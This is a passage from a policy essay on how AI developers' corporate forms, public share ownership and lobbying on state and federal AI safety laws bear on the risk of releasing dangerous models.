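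These sums are enormous, but they do not remove the reason to release a dangerous model. In the release example, a fund with 5 percent of the company gains $17.5 million from the early release, and the other shareholders gain $332.5 million. Outsiders lose $950 million, so even if the fund gave them its entire gain, they would recover less than 2 cents on the dollar. If the fund owned the whole company and did the same, they would recover about 37 cents.

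The money may also go to people other than those the company harmed. A grant for cancer research does not compensate a shopkeeper who lost her savings when an AI agent attacked her bank. And if the company causes a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, the fund's shares in the company become worthless just when the victims need help.

A public share of the profits works better against economic disruption. If AI replaces many workers, the companies that build it will probably be very valuable, so a public fund would have the most money when the most people needed it. The fund would still have to spend that money on those workers, including workers outside the United States.

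Public ownership can change a company's decisions if it comes with votes. Suppose the 300 million outsiders in the release example owned the company equally. Together they would gain $350 million from the early release and lose $950 million, so they would be better off voting to wait. Their dividends would be no larger than a charity's would be with the same shares, but the people who bore the harm would control the board.

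Governments that buy shares in a company do not always use their votes to influence it. When the United States acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A government with a large stake in an AI company may also hesitate to impose a rule that would lower the share price. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest a more limited arrangement, in which the government appoints one or a few directors but never a majority. Those directors could warn regulators about a danger, and the government would not need to own any shares.

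### Lobbying for costly rules

Defenders of the PBC form can argue that it lets a company support laws that would reduce its profits, because the directors do not have to show a benefit to shareholders.

Anthropic's record gives this some support. In September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally helped fund Leading the Future, a rival group that opposes strict state regulation and campaigned against a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

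But the PBC form does not explain these differences well. After OpenAI became a PBC in October 2025, Brockman's political group continued its campaign. In Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the whole voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, although Google's parent is a conventional corporation. Meta, also a conventional corporation, refused to sign.

California's SB 1047, a stricter bill from 2024, is a better test because it would have let the attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, then under a nonprofit's control, opposed it, as did Google and Meta. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had given up its PBC status three months earlier, supported it. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.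 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Anthropic's first request was reasonable if it feared that officials would penalize harmless mistakes. But it would also have delayed enforcement, which is a serious weakness when the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for. A PBC's directors can therefore support regulation in general and still lobby against the part that would cost their company most.

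Supporting a law also puts a company at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, because the law delays its rivals too. According to Barmann, both OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill now before Congress. Their support is consistent with concern for the public, but a company might also prefer one federal law because complying with it would cost less than complying with many different state laws.

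### Whether lawmakers hold back

Critics of the PBC form fear the opposite effect on legislation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think the greatest risk of unusual governance may be that it gives regulators a false sense of security.

So far, neither California's nor New York's AI law exempts PBCs. Both apply according to a developer's size and the computing power it uses. California sued OpenAI about a year after the company restructured. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

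The closest example of officials holding back is the decision by the two attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. They might have gone to court if OpenAI had not made promises about its governance, so those promises did take the place of a legal fight. But the attorneys general were deciding what a charity could do with its assets, not whether to pass a safety law.

Companies' voluntary practices may influence what legislators require. SB 53 requires the kind of safety framework that the leading developers were already publishing. This made the law easier to write and pass, but it also meant that legislators started from what the companies had found acceptable. They might have set stricter requirements if the companies had been doing less voluntarily.

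McDonnell and Rozenshtein propose rewarding companies for good governance. A regulator could inspect a better-governed company less often or let it design more of its own tests. The government could also prefer such companies when it awards contracts, or let only companies with an approved structure develop AI. These rewards would offset some of the advantage that profit-seeking competitors have in raising money.

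The regulator would first need to know which structures work. If PBC status alone qualified a company for lighter inspection, Meta could qualify just by converting. A regulator could instead reward something it can check, such as a good result from an independent audit, and offer the same terms to conventional corporations.
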